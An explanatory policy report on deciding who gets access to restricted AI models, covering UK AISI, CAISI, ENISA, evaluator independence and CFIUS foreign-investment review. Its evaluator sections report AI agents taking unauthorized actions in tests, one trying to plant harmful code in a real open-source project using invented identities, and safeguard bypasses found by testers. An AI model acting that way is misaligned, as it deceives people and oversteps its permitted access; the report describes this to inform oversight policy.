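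The main reason to hide the criteria is that people with bad intentions could design around them. If the rule were that no foreign investor may hold more than 10 percent, the investor behind the fund would buy 9.9 percent. Rules that depend on one number have this weakness. It matters much less for a rule that applicants must name every beneficial owner, list their large foreign loans and customers, and disclose any foreign law that could force them to hand over findings. Knowing that rule in advance doesn't help dishonest applicants much, because they still have to lie on a signed form and hope that no agency knows better. It does help honest applicants a lot, because they can fix problems before applying. Larkfield, for example, could replace its foreign lender, which would make everybody safer.

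This kind of secrecy also keeps the details of the framework from people who should have them, such as the two security engineers at a pump-software company in Ohio, but probably not from a capable foreign intelligence service. Staff at several of the world's largest technology companies have been through the framework, and Axios published an outline of it soon after the August meeting.

Deadlines do not need to be secret. The public order already includes the 30-day limit for the government's own access, and a promise to answer applicants within, say, three weeks would not reveal how officials decide.

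Reasons for refusal are harder to disclose, because even a vague reason can reveal what the agency knows. An agency could safely tell Larkfield that it failed because of weak password controls, and Larkfield could then fix them. But if every public record shows the Delaware fund to be American and the agency refuses Larkfield because of "foreign control," the investor abroad would learn that someone had traced the money.

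The government could give its reason by default, at least as a category such as security, ownership or capacity to repair, and withhold it only when an official certifies that even the category would expose a source. Someone outside the deciding office who has a security clearance could then review the full file on Larkfield's behalf. Larkfield might still never learn about the investor, but someone other than the original official would have checked that the intelligence was about the right fund.

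## Safety evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute and independent testers

The White House also influences early access for organizations that test models for danger. In September 2026 it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until US agencies had tested them. In October the British government announced that the institute would keep its early access. Nothing in the reports suggested that the institute had leaked anything or lacked skill.

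### What the institute did before September

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set it up in November 2023. It has no legal power to make a developer share a model. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

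For a long time, evaluators could rely on developers' goodwill for early access. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that customers never see, and internal security information. The researchers tried to get around early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defenses in response. A tester who first sees a model after its release can still find weaknesses in the safeguards, but the developer can no longer fix them before launch.

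In April 2026 the institute published a test of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

According to a report in August, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and made up false identities to win over a maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have seen the same behavior. Ticong reports that Anthropic blamed both its security controls and the model, and paused some outside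 cyber evaluations.

### The loss of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1. In the second week of September the Financial Times reported that the institute had not received it beforehand, the first time that a developer had kept a major model from it until after launch. Two weeks later, Politico reported the White House request. Several of the main claims rest on unnamed people:

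| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. Anthropic announced that only certain US organizations could use the model. | Anthropic declined to submit the model but gave it to comparable US organizations. |
| The White House asked for US tests first | No named official confirmed it at the time. | A senior US official described the policy to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. |
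| The White House reversed its position | Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its pre-release access. | The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its decision after Narayan lobbied for it. |

Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the request caused the loss of access to Mythos 5.1, but it is unclear whether it did. The request became public on September 24, more than three weeks after the release, though officials may have made it privately much earlier. The senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

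However, the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September 3 release, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Either US agencies had finished with Astra in time, or officials had not yet asked OpenAI to wait. Anthropic's pause in outside evaluations could also explain the decision about Mythos 5.1, but not why comparable American organizations reportedly got the model. Anthropic has not given a reason.

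Whatever the reason, UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, so it could not check whether the model behaved better than Mythos 5. After the August report, Anthropic ran its own simulation and found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from about 80 percent with Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if it holds up outside Anthropic's tests. UK AISI was the obvious organization to repeat the test because it had reported the original behavior.

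### The case for testing in America first

The official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, since a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them.

But the official's first reason was "Because they're American companies," so the institute could not have moved up the queue by improving its security or hiring better staff. The request resembles the argument over computing capacity in April, when officials also wanted the US government served first.

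Going second can also mean getting no access before release. If US agencies use the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, and the developer then releases the model to everyone, the British testers get it on the same day as the public. They would get a head start only if the developer delayed the release or began with a period of restricted access.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, The Next Web reported. The order of testing might matter less if the American testers could do everything the British ones do.

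### How matters stand in December

Narayan announced on October 12 that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He said he was "very confident" of this, but that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when it covered the reversal (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

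Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it probably understates the gap in access. Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days by the time of the Telegraph report.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent. He also wants other countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes new money for testing but no new power to obtain models. It does not say whether the institute tested Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra before their November launches. Such testing would be the best evidence that access has returned.

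Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argued in September that any UK strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious," because the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal weakens his argument only slightly, since the arrangement is still voluntary and US officials could make the same request again.

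The AI Security Institute does not need permission to test open-weight models. Anyone can download them, so no government can keep them from British testers. The institute has found that the leading open-weight models match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Europe's cybersecurity agency

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited about three months for Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic would let the agency join Project Glasswing. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the invitation followed a May 29 meeting with the European Commission, but an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access.

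The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source who was still negotiating the terms. The June export controls then cut off all foreign users. It is hard to tell how much Europe's preparations and Washington's controls each contributed to the delay.

On September 10, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). But the agency still lacked Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Anthropic's October rules may have since given ENISA access, because they moved existing Glasswing members to a tier that covers the later versions.

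ENISA's access is less useful for safety than the institute's was. ENISA began three months after Anthropic's partners started using Mythos 5, so its findings could help Europe prepare for the model but came too late to change the safeguards at launch.

### The US agreements with five developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office in the US Commerce Department, has agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, when the office was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute.

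These agreements are voluntary too. CAISI focuses on what it calls "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks on American infrastructure and help with chemical or biological weapons. Some companies have disclosed much more than others about what they provide. Rozen and Godoy report in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that Anthropic gave CAISI unreleased models along with documents on known weaknesses and safety mechanisms. Google promised access to its "proprietary models" and data, while Microsoft did not specify which models it would share.

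The testing has led to fixes. CAISI found that a user could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in it, and Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. CAISI also helped find a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The flaw would have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

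### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out criteria for outside evaluators. Its safety and security chapter, from July 2025, covers the most capable models. Developers that follow it have outside evaluators test each serious risk in addition to their own staff. An independent evaluator is adequately qualified if it meets three conditions:

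1. It has significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in testing models.
2. It has appropriate information security, both internally and in its dealings with outsiders.
3. It has agreed to protect the developer's confidential information, if it needs any.

A developer may go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when, for the risk in question, the model is at least about as safe as a reference model that the developer has good grounds to consider safe. The second is when the developer searched for an evaluator early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

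The second exception is open to abuse. A developer could offer a week of testing with no payment and a strict gag clause, then report that it had tried if nobody applied. The code partly guards against this by requiring adequate access, time and resources for evaluators, but somebody would have to examine the offer's terms to see whether it was genuine.

None of the three conditions concerns who owns or funds the evaluator. Millrace, the hypothetical security firm with a foreign parent, might meet all of them if its eleven staff were good testers with secure machines. The code calls for evaluators to be "independent," but a developer would need a more detailed rule to decide whether Millrace was. The code also doesn't entitle any particular evaluator to model access, so Anthropic could satisfy it by using a qualified private firm without giving UK AISI access.

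### Why evaluators need different vetting

Larkfield, the pump-software company, can do useful work with filters in place because it only wants to find and repair flaws in its own code. An evaluator usually needs to turn the filters off. If a model refuses to write an exploit, the evaluator learns that the safeguard works, but not what would happen if someone got around it. Testing that requires a version with weaker safeguards, and sometimes a view of the model's internals, so a small evaluator may need more dangerous access than a large bank.

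This makes security more important for evaluators than for most defenders, and that includes keeping the model inside the test environment. UK AISI is expert and state-backed, with no known ties to a hostile government, but an agent in one of its tests still tried to plant code in a real project. ITPro also reports that a private testing firm, Irregular, was the source of "misconfigurations" behind incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Checking ownership would not have prevented any of this. A developer could ask to see how the evaluator isolates its test machines, and have someone try to break out of them before the real model is run there.

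Monitoring is more difficult with evaluators. Anthropic can reasonably keep 30 days of Larkfield's requests and check them for misuse. But if it studied an evaluator's requests, it could learn the test questions and train the next model to pass them. The EU code therefore tells developers not to store or analyze an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without its permission. However, an evaluator with weaker safeguards and no monitoring is where a dishonest employee could most easily misuse the model unnoticed. As a possible compromise, the evaluator could keep complete logs itself, and a third party could open them if there were signs of misuse.

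A foreign government that controlled Larkfield could demand its list of flaws, but one that controlled an evaluator could also change the results. It might have the evaluator exaggerate a danger to delay an American model, or hide a weakness in the safeguards so that the government's hackers could use it later.

A blanket ban on foreign-controlled organizations would still be a mistake, because it would exclude UK AISI, which is part of a foreign government, while admitting a careless American startup. US reviews of foreign investment already make limited exceptions for some investors from allied countries. An allied government's evaluators have a stronger claim to an exception, since they have no stake in an American developer's sales.

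According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If so, excluding a well-run evaluator that never holds the weights would do little to prevent theft.

### Money, staff and the right to publish

Evaluators also have to be independent of the developer, and they show this in different ways. SecureBio lets developers cover its costs for some assessments, while METR, a California nonprofit that tests how well models can act on their own, says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. METR does accept free model access and computing credits from them, which are worth money and which it needs for much of its work. It therefore still depends on developers, though less than it would if it also took payment.

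In a 2025 description of its external testing, OpenAI says it offers assessors payment that does not depend on their findings, though some decline it. The company also says it reviews what they publish for confidential material and factual errors.

That kind of review can turn into control over the conclusions. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication because METR had received sensitive information. METR said its other reports did not require such approval. This disclosure lets readers take the approval into account. SecureBio's rule against redacting unfavorable findings is better for the public, but a developer could still call an embarrassing result a business secret, so someone else would have to settle disputes.

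Staff move between developers and evaluators in both directions. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US institute under President Biden, has since joined Anthropic, Insurance Journal reports. Neither move suggests anything improper, and an evaluator that refused to hire from developers would lose many of the people who understand the models. The conflicts to look for are more specific, such as a tester still owning shares in the developer or negotiating for a job there. An evaluator can ask its staff to declare these interests and keep anyone who has them off the relevant tests.

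### The danger of lenient testers

A developer can improve its chance of a favorable report, even with honest evaluators, by hiring several and publishing only the most favorable one. Suppose five evaluators each have an 80 percent chance of finding a particular dangerous ability. If the developer hires one, a model with that ability will get a clean report 20 percent of the time. If it hires all five, the chance of at least one clean report rises to about 67 percent (one minus 0.8 to the fifth power), assuming that they miss things independently. Evaluators with similar methods would tend to miss the same things, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 20 percent.

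To fix this, the developer would have to name its evaluators before testing began and let all of them publish. Rules about payment would not help, because all five evaluators worked honestly.

A developer could also stop inviting its harshest tester to evaluate later models. UK AISI published embarrassing findings about Mythos 5 in August and did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before that model's release on September 1. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and its public acknowledgment of the August problems is some evidence that it wasn't. OpenAI's agents had also taken unauthorized actions in the institute's tests, and OpenAI still gave the institute access to GPT-6 Astra. But an evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill has to consider whether its next report will jeopardize its access, and this could soften its findings even if no developer ever threatened it. Ed Newton-Rex,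 who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the FT report that such an institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

If testing were mandatory, developers couldn't refuse it, but the government's choice of tester would matter more. A government that wants American models released quickly has reason to prefer a tester that works fast and finds little, while one in a dispute with a developer, as the Trump administration was with Anthropic, might prefer a tester that reports many problems. CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the June export controls. Its researchers still reportedly thought Anthropic's safeguards were strong, which is a good sign, but the public heard this from Anthropic. The NSA's tests are even harder to check because they are classified. A second tester that answers to another government helps guard against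 both kinds of bias. The September request would have weakened that safeguard by letting the US government decide when the second tester could start.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help build a domestic testing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that met them. This would help because a developer could no longer decide alone which testers are competent. But if the institute were responsible for the growth of British testing firms, it might be reluctant to set a standard that most of them would fail, or to offend the American developers they hope to have as clients.

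Certification also lets the developer pick the most lenient firm on the list. A public body could instead assign a firm from the list, perhaps at random, and let the developer object only for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest or poor security. This would be slower, and a randomly chosen firm might know less about the particular model. For a risk like biological weapons, only a handful of firms may be qualified, so the same few would be chosen repeatedly.

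A simpler protection is to let evaluators disclose that they asked for a model and did not get it. De Zoete was free to acknowledge publicly that the institute lacked Mythos 5.1. A small private firm under a confidentiality agreement might not be, and it would have more to lose by speaking.

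## CFIUS: how it judges foreign control and sets conditions

The officials who objected to a South Korean carrier in June 2026 never said publicly what the carrier's ties to China were. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has to be more specific in its own cases, at least internally. Before it restricts a foreign investment, it must determine what power the investor would gain over the business and find credible evidence of the harm that could follow.

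President Ford set up the committee in 1975. The Treasury chairs it, and its other members include the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Homeland Security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also takes part, so the committee can draw on intelligence about an investor. The committee's powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, and most of the detailed rules are in part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

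### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of a US business, some smaller investments in sensitive businesses, and purchases of real estate near places such as military bases. It considers who owns the buyer as well as the buyer's own nationality. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes one German drug company's attempt to buy another. CFIUS flagged the deal because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm and the target had operations in the United States.

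CFIUS also treats a company incorporated in Delaware or Ohio as a foreign person if foreigners control it. But under the June export-control order, Millrace, the Ohio security firm with a foreign parent, would have counted as American.

However, CFIUS needs a transaction to review. If Larkfield's only foreign ties were its lender and its state-owned customer, CFIUS would normally have no role, because nobody would be buying any part of the company. Under part 800, an ordinary loan doesn't count as an investment unless it gives the lender rights like an owner's, or a default is about to give the lender control.

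Most filings are voluntary. Filing is mandatory for certain deals involving critical technologies, which are mainly export-controlled items. It is also mandatory for some deals in which a foreign government has a large stake in the buyer and the buyer acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets that interest at 25 percent of the votes.

Companies file voluntarily because clearance gives them a "safe harbor," meaning CFIUS won't reopen the deal unless somebody lied to it or seriously broke an agreement. An investor that doesn't file can complete the purchase but may be ordered to sell years later. According to CFIUS's annual report for 2025, the committee identified thousands of potential deals that nobody had filed. It investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

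### One filing from start to decision

Suppose Larkfield's founders still own the whole company, and the Delaware fund backed by the foreign investor has agreed to buy 40 percent of it and take three of the five board seats.

The parties could start with a declaration, a short form that costs nothing to file. CFIUS would have 30 days to clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or tell the parties that it can't decide based on the declaration. In the last case, they could still go ahead, but without the safe harbor. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 92 of 140 declarations, asked for a notice in 36 cases and could not decide in 11.

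With this investor, a good lawyer would probably skip the declaration and file a notice, which is longer and can carry a fee of up to $300,000, depending on the size of the deal. Chinese investors seem to prefer notices too. From 2023 through 2025 they filed 87, more than investors from any other country, but only nine declarations.

Once CFIUS accepts the notice, it has 45 days for a first review. If it still has concerns, it can investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. If it then refers the deal to the President, the President has 15 days to decide. The whole process can take up to 120 days. A deal involving critical infrastructure goes to investigation unless CFIUS determines that the deal will not harm national security. In 2025, 114 of the 207 notices went to investigation.

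In practice, the process can take longer because parties who run out of time often withdraw the notice and refile it, which restarts the clock. Parties withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51. CSIS reports that some practitioners tell clients to allow five or six months. The clock also stops during government shutdowns, such as the one from October 1 to November 12, 2025.

Only the President can prohibit a deal, and the decision must be public. Most deals that fail over national security concerns end before the President decides. In 2025, parties abandoned seven deals after CFIUS either told them that no conditions would resolve its concerns or proposed conditions they would not accept. The President blocked two of the deals filed that year.

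### The control test

The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) currently defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity," whether or not anyone uses it. The power can be indirect and can come from shares, board seats, contracts or an informal understanding.

The important matters include selling the main assets, closing a plant, approving the budget, and hiring or firing senior managers. They also include deciding how the business treats its confidential technical information and appointing or dismissing employees with access to sensitive technology. An investor that could choose Larkfield's two security engineers might therefore control the company in the legal sense, even with very few shares.

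No percentage of shares settles the question. The regulation works through several examples, and in some of them an investor with a smaller stake has control while one with a larger stake doesn't:

| Foreign stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent | Can veto important decisions, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
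| 13 percent | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20 percent | Two standard protections and an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |
| 50 percent, split among five investors | The five have an informal arrangement to act together | Yes |
| 50 percent, split among five investors | The five have no such arrangement | No |

A veto can amount to control because an executive who needs one investor's support to keep a job will listen to that investor. But almost anyone who buys a minority stake wants some vetoes, so the regulation lists protections that do not confer control by themselves. They let a minority investor block a sale of substantially all the company's assets or a voluntary bankruptcy, and stop the company from making contracts with its majority owners or guaranteeing their debts. They also let the investor buy enough new shares to keep its percentage,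 and prevent changes to the rights attached to its class of shares, including changes made by amending the charter. CFIUS considers other protections case by case.

The fund's three board seats clearly give it control of Larkfield. If it instead took one seat and a veto over the annual budget, it could never outvote the founders, but it would probably still have control, because approving the budget is one of the important matters.

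CFIUS exempts stakes of 10 percent or less only if the investor holds them solely as a passive investment, so a small stake with a set of vetoes doesn't qualify. Because the test is flexible, investors with unusual rights can't always tell in advance how CFIUS will classify them.

### Access without control

In 2018 Congress extended the committee's authority to some non-controlling investments in businesses that deal with critical technologies, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Larkfield would probably count as such a business because of its work for water systems.

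According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, such an investment can fall under review if the investor gains any one of three things: access to important technical information that isn't public; a board seat, a place as a board observer, or the right to nominate a director; or a say, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about the sensitive technology, data or infrastructure. An investor with 3 percent of Larkfield and a place as a board observer could therefore fall under review, even though it could only listen to the directors and not vote at their meetings.

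The technical information includes knowledge of how critical infrastructure works and where its security is weak. Larkfield's file of unpatched flaws would be a clear example. A progress report without technical details doesn't count. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information* gives the example of a company that will tell a fund when it has finished a prototype but share no technical details, and concludes that the fund doesn't gain access to such information. By the same reasoning, Larkfield could tell a foreign shareholder that it had completed a security review, but not what the review had found.

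The rule covers only what the investment gives the investor. It would not apply if a shareholder with no special rights learned about the flaws by asking a founder over dinner.

### The investors behind a fund

Investment funds make both tests harder to apply. In a typical fund, a general partner manages the fund, and limited partners supply most of the money and are supposed to stay out of the decisions.

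A foreign limited partner can sit on a fund's advisory committee without bringing the investment under review if the investment meets the conditions in eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*. The general partner must not be foreign and must manage the fund alone. Neither the committee nor the foreign partner may control the fund's investment decisions, and the foreign partner must not be able to choose or dismiss the general partner by itself. The foreign partner also must not get confidential technical information, a board seat or a say in how the business runs.

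A foreign state's pension fund could therefore supply 60 percent of a fund's money and remain outside this part of the review. That is reasonable as a test of control, but the pension fund may still have a lot of influence, because a general partner that hopes to raise another fund in three years has good reason to keep its largest investor happy.

CFIUS can at least ask who a fund's limited partners are. Treasury guidance from 2023 makes clear that promising investors confidentiality doesn't excuse a fund from answering. The Treasury has also been trying out a new, more detailed questionnaire on frequent investors. *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) proposes that investors name everyone who directly or indirectly holds more than 5 percent of their votes or economic interest. They would also describe their limited partners, the members of their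 funds' advisory committees, and whoever holds their debt. If the fund that wants to buy into Larkfield answered honestly, CFIUS would learn who the investor behind the Luxembourg company is.

### Investors from allied countries

The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) created an exception for some investors from selected allied countries, called "excepted investors". The first countries selected were Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and New Zealand joined in 2022. Japan and South Korea, also close US allies, were not among these four.

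To qualify, a British company must have its principal place of business in an excepted country or the United States, and at least three quarters of its directors must come from those countries. Under *31 C.F.R. § 800.233*, investors from those countries must also hold a majority of the company if its shares trade mainly on an exchange in one of them, and at least 80 percent if they don't. A private London firm in which a Chinese investor held 30 percent would not qualify.

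Excepted investors are exempt only from review of non-controlling investments and from mandatory filings. CFIUS can still review a deal that gives one of them control. An investor can also lose the exception for a deal if it stops meeting the conditions within three years of the deal. This is better than trusting or excluding everyone from a given country, because CFIUS checks who owns the allied company and keeps checking during that period.

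### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

If a deal falls under its authority, CFIUS has to judge how dangerous it is by assessing threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security. Vulnerability is how much the nature of the US business exposes national security to harm. Consequence is the damage that could reasonably result if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability. The committee must have credible evidence of the risk and find that other laws do not deal with it adequately.

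Suppose the investor behind the Delaware fund has bought other companies and passed their designs to a security service in its home country, so the threat is high. The fund first tries to buy a foundry in Toledo that casts iron housings for pumps. A dozen other foundries make the same product, and this one has no sensitive data and no government customers. The investor couldn't do much harm with the foundry, so CFIUS could clear the deal despite the high threat.

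If the fund then bid for Larkfield, it would gain control over software that runs the pumps in a few hundred water systems. It might also gain the means to send them a malicious update, which could cut off water to several hundred towns on the same day. CFIUS would probably oppose this purchase or set conditions so strict that the fund gave up. A Norwegian pension fund with a clean record might be able to buy Larkfield without any conditions, because the threat would be much lower even though the business would be just as vulnerable.

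The foundry might fail too if it were next to a missile range. Closeness to sensitive government sites is one of eight categories of risk in CFIUS's risk matrix, a public summary from the committee's staff. Under cybersecurity, a business can be vulnerable because it protects sensitive customers, which would make Millrace a concern, or because its own defenses are poor, which might make Larkfield one.

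The matrix contains no scores or weights, so officials have a lot of discretion. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the purchase of U.S. Steel by Nippon Steel, a Japanese company. In June, after a second CFIUS review, President Trump allowed it under a mitigation agreement that gave the US government special rights over U.S. Steel. The buyer and the business were the same, and while the new conditions may explain part of the change, politics probably played a part too. The three-part analysis is valuable because it requires officials to state their concerns, but they can still reach different conclusions about the same deal.

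### Conditions, and what happened at T-Mobile

CFIUS can clear a risky deal if the parties accept a mitigation agreement, but it must expect the conditions to work and be able to verify and enforce them. Agreements from 2025 required companies to separate computer networks, keep equipment in the United States, limit communication with the foreign investor, or appoint a government-approved security officer. Some also required outside monitors or audits.

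The best-known failure involved T-Mobile US, which is controlled by Deutsche Telekom, a company from Germany, a US ally. T-Mobile accepted a national security agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. The agreement is confidential, and the Treasury's public notice of the penalty shows only that T-Mobile had to protect certain sensitive data from unauthorized access and report incidents promptly to CFIUS.

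The merger closed in April 2020. According to the Treasury, between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorized access to some of the data. It also failed to report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit the harm. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed US national security and fined the company $60 million, its largest penalty at the time.

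T-Mobile described the events as much less serious. It told Reuters that technical problems during the merger had affected information from a small number of law-enforcement requests, that the data never left the law-enforcement community, and that it had reported the matter promptly. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate, but neither side suggested that Deutsche Telekom had tried to get the data. T-Mobile seems to have broken its promises because of ordinary problems in merging two large computer systems.

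The Treasury has not fully explained how CFIUS learned of the violations. Its complaint that some reports were late suggests that the committee depended at least partly on T-Mobile to report them. The public found out in August 2024, more than three years after the last incident, when the Treasury named the company. The Treasury had not named companies in its earlier penalty announcements.

T-Mobile's $60 million fine was less than seven hours of its 2023 revenue, so the money alone may not have hurt much. The publicity and the possibility that CFIUS would reopen an approved deal after a serious violation each probably mattered more. Later in 2024, the Treasury raised the maximum fine for several kinds of violation from $250,000 to $5 million.

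### Ralls and the right to an answer

Investors usually can't appeal the substance of a decision, because section 721 bars courts from reviewing the President's findings. They do have some procedural rights, which a company called Ralls won in court.

Ralls belonged to two Chinese citizens who worked for Sany, a Chinese manufacturer. In March 2012 Ralls bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around restricted airspace where the US Navy trained. It filed with CFIUS only after the purchase. The committee ordered Ralls to stop work, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects and remove what it had built. Nobody had shown Ralls the evidence or told it exactly what the problem was.

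Ralls sued, and in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in its favor. The court accepted that judges could not second-guess the President's view of national security, but it held that the order had taken property from Ralls without the due process the Constitution requires. The government had to tell the company what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to reply, but could keep the classified evidence secret.

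Despite the ruling, Ralls did not keep the wind farms, and the two sides settled in 2015 on terms that let it sell them. Since then, CFIUS has generally given parties an unclassified explanation of its concerns. Parties can use the explanation to correct mistakes, such as an official confusing two holding companies with similar names, but it helps less when the important evidence is classified. The constitutional argument depended on Ralls already owning the projects, so an organization applying for access to a restricted AI model would have a weaker claim.

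### Fewer conditions, with time limits

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 in 2024. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that this was the first increase since 2022 and came entirely from short declarations. CFIUS finished 67 percent of cases within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting time when the government was without funding.

The committee rarely imposes conditions. In 2025 it required a mitigation agreement or order to clear 15 of the 207 notices, about 7 percent. At the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, some of them many years old, after ending 23 that year. Agencies made 40 site visits. In 2024 they made 79, and CFIUS issued five civil penalties, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. The report for 2025 mentions no new fines.

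The law firm Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* attributes the lower mitigation figures partly to gaps in government funding, but notes that fewer agreements also fit the administration's policy. In February 2025, President Trump's America First Investment Policy called for conditions that companies can complete within a specific time, instead of open-ended and expensive obligations.

There is a good case for time limits on agreements. Somebody has to keep reading the reports under every permanent agreement, and a 2024 Government Accountability Office review, which CSIS cites, found that monitoring strains the committee's resources. A company also has little reason to invest in better security if it will have to pay for an outside monitor forever.

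But some risks have no fixed end date. If CFIUS told Larkfield to move its update server from Luxembourg to Ohio, the company could do it in six weeks and the condition could end. A condition that it keep its list of flaws from the foreign investor would have to last as long as the investor held shares. T-Mobile's violations began two years after it signed, when a merger put new strain on its systems. The 2025 agreements still included annual reports, audits and permanent security committees, so officials seem to accept that some conditions can't have an end date.

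### The Known Investor Program

The same 2025 policy promised faster treatment for investors who could show "verifiable distance and independence" from foreign adversaries (Squire Patton Boggs, *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*). The Treasury plans to do this by collecting information about frequent investors before they file, so that officials don't have to start each review from scratch. It began a pilot in 2025 with a small group of investors, whose names it keeps confidential. The full program should begin in 2027, according to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, September 2026).

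To be eligible under the draft rules, an investor must have filed at least three separate deals in the past three years and expect to file another within 12 months. It can't have its headquarters in an adversary country, or have a director or officer who is a national of one. It is also ineligible if an adversary government or a company on certain US blacklists holds more than 10 percent of it or can appoint a director. For other companies and individuals from adversary countries, the limit is 25 percent.

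The Treasury Department's draft also requires investors to disclose every stake above 5 percent, so CFIUS would see an adversary government's stake just below the ownership limit and could still object to a deal.

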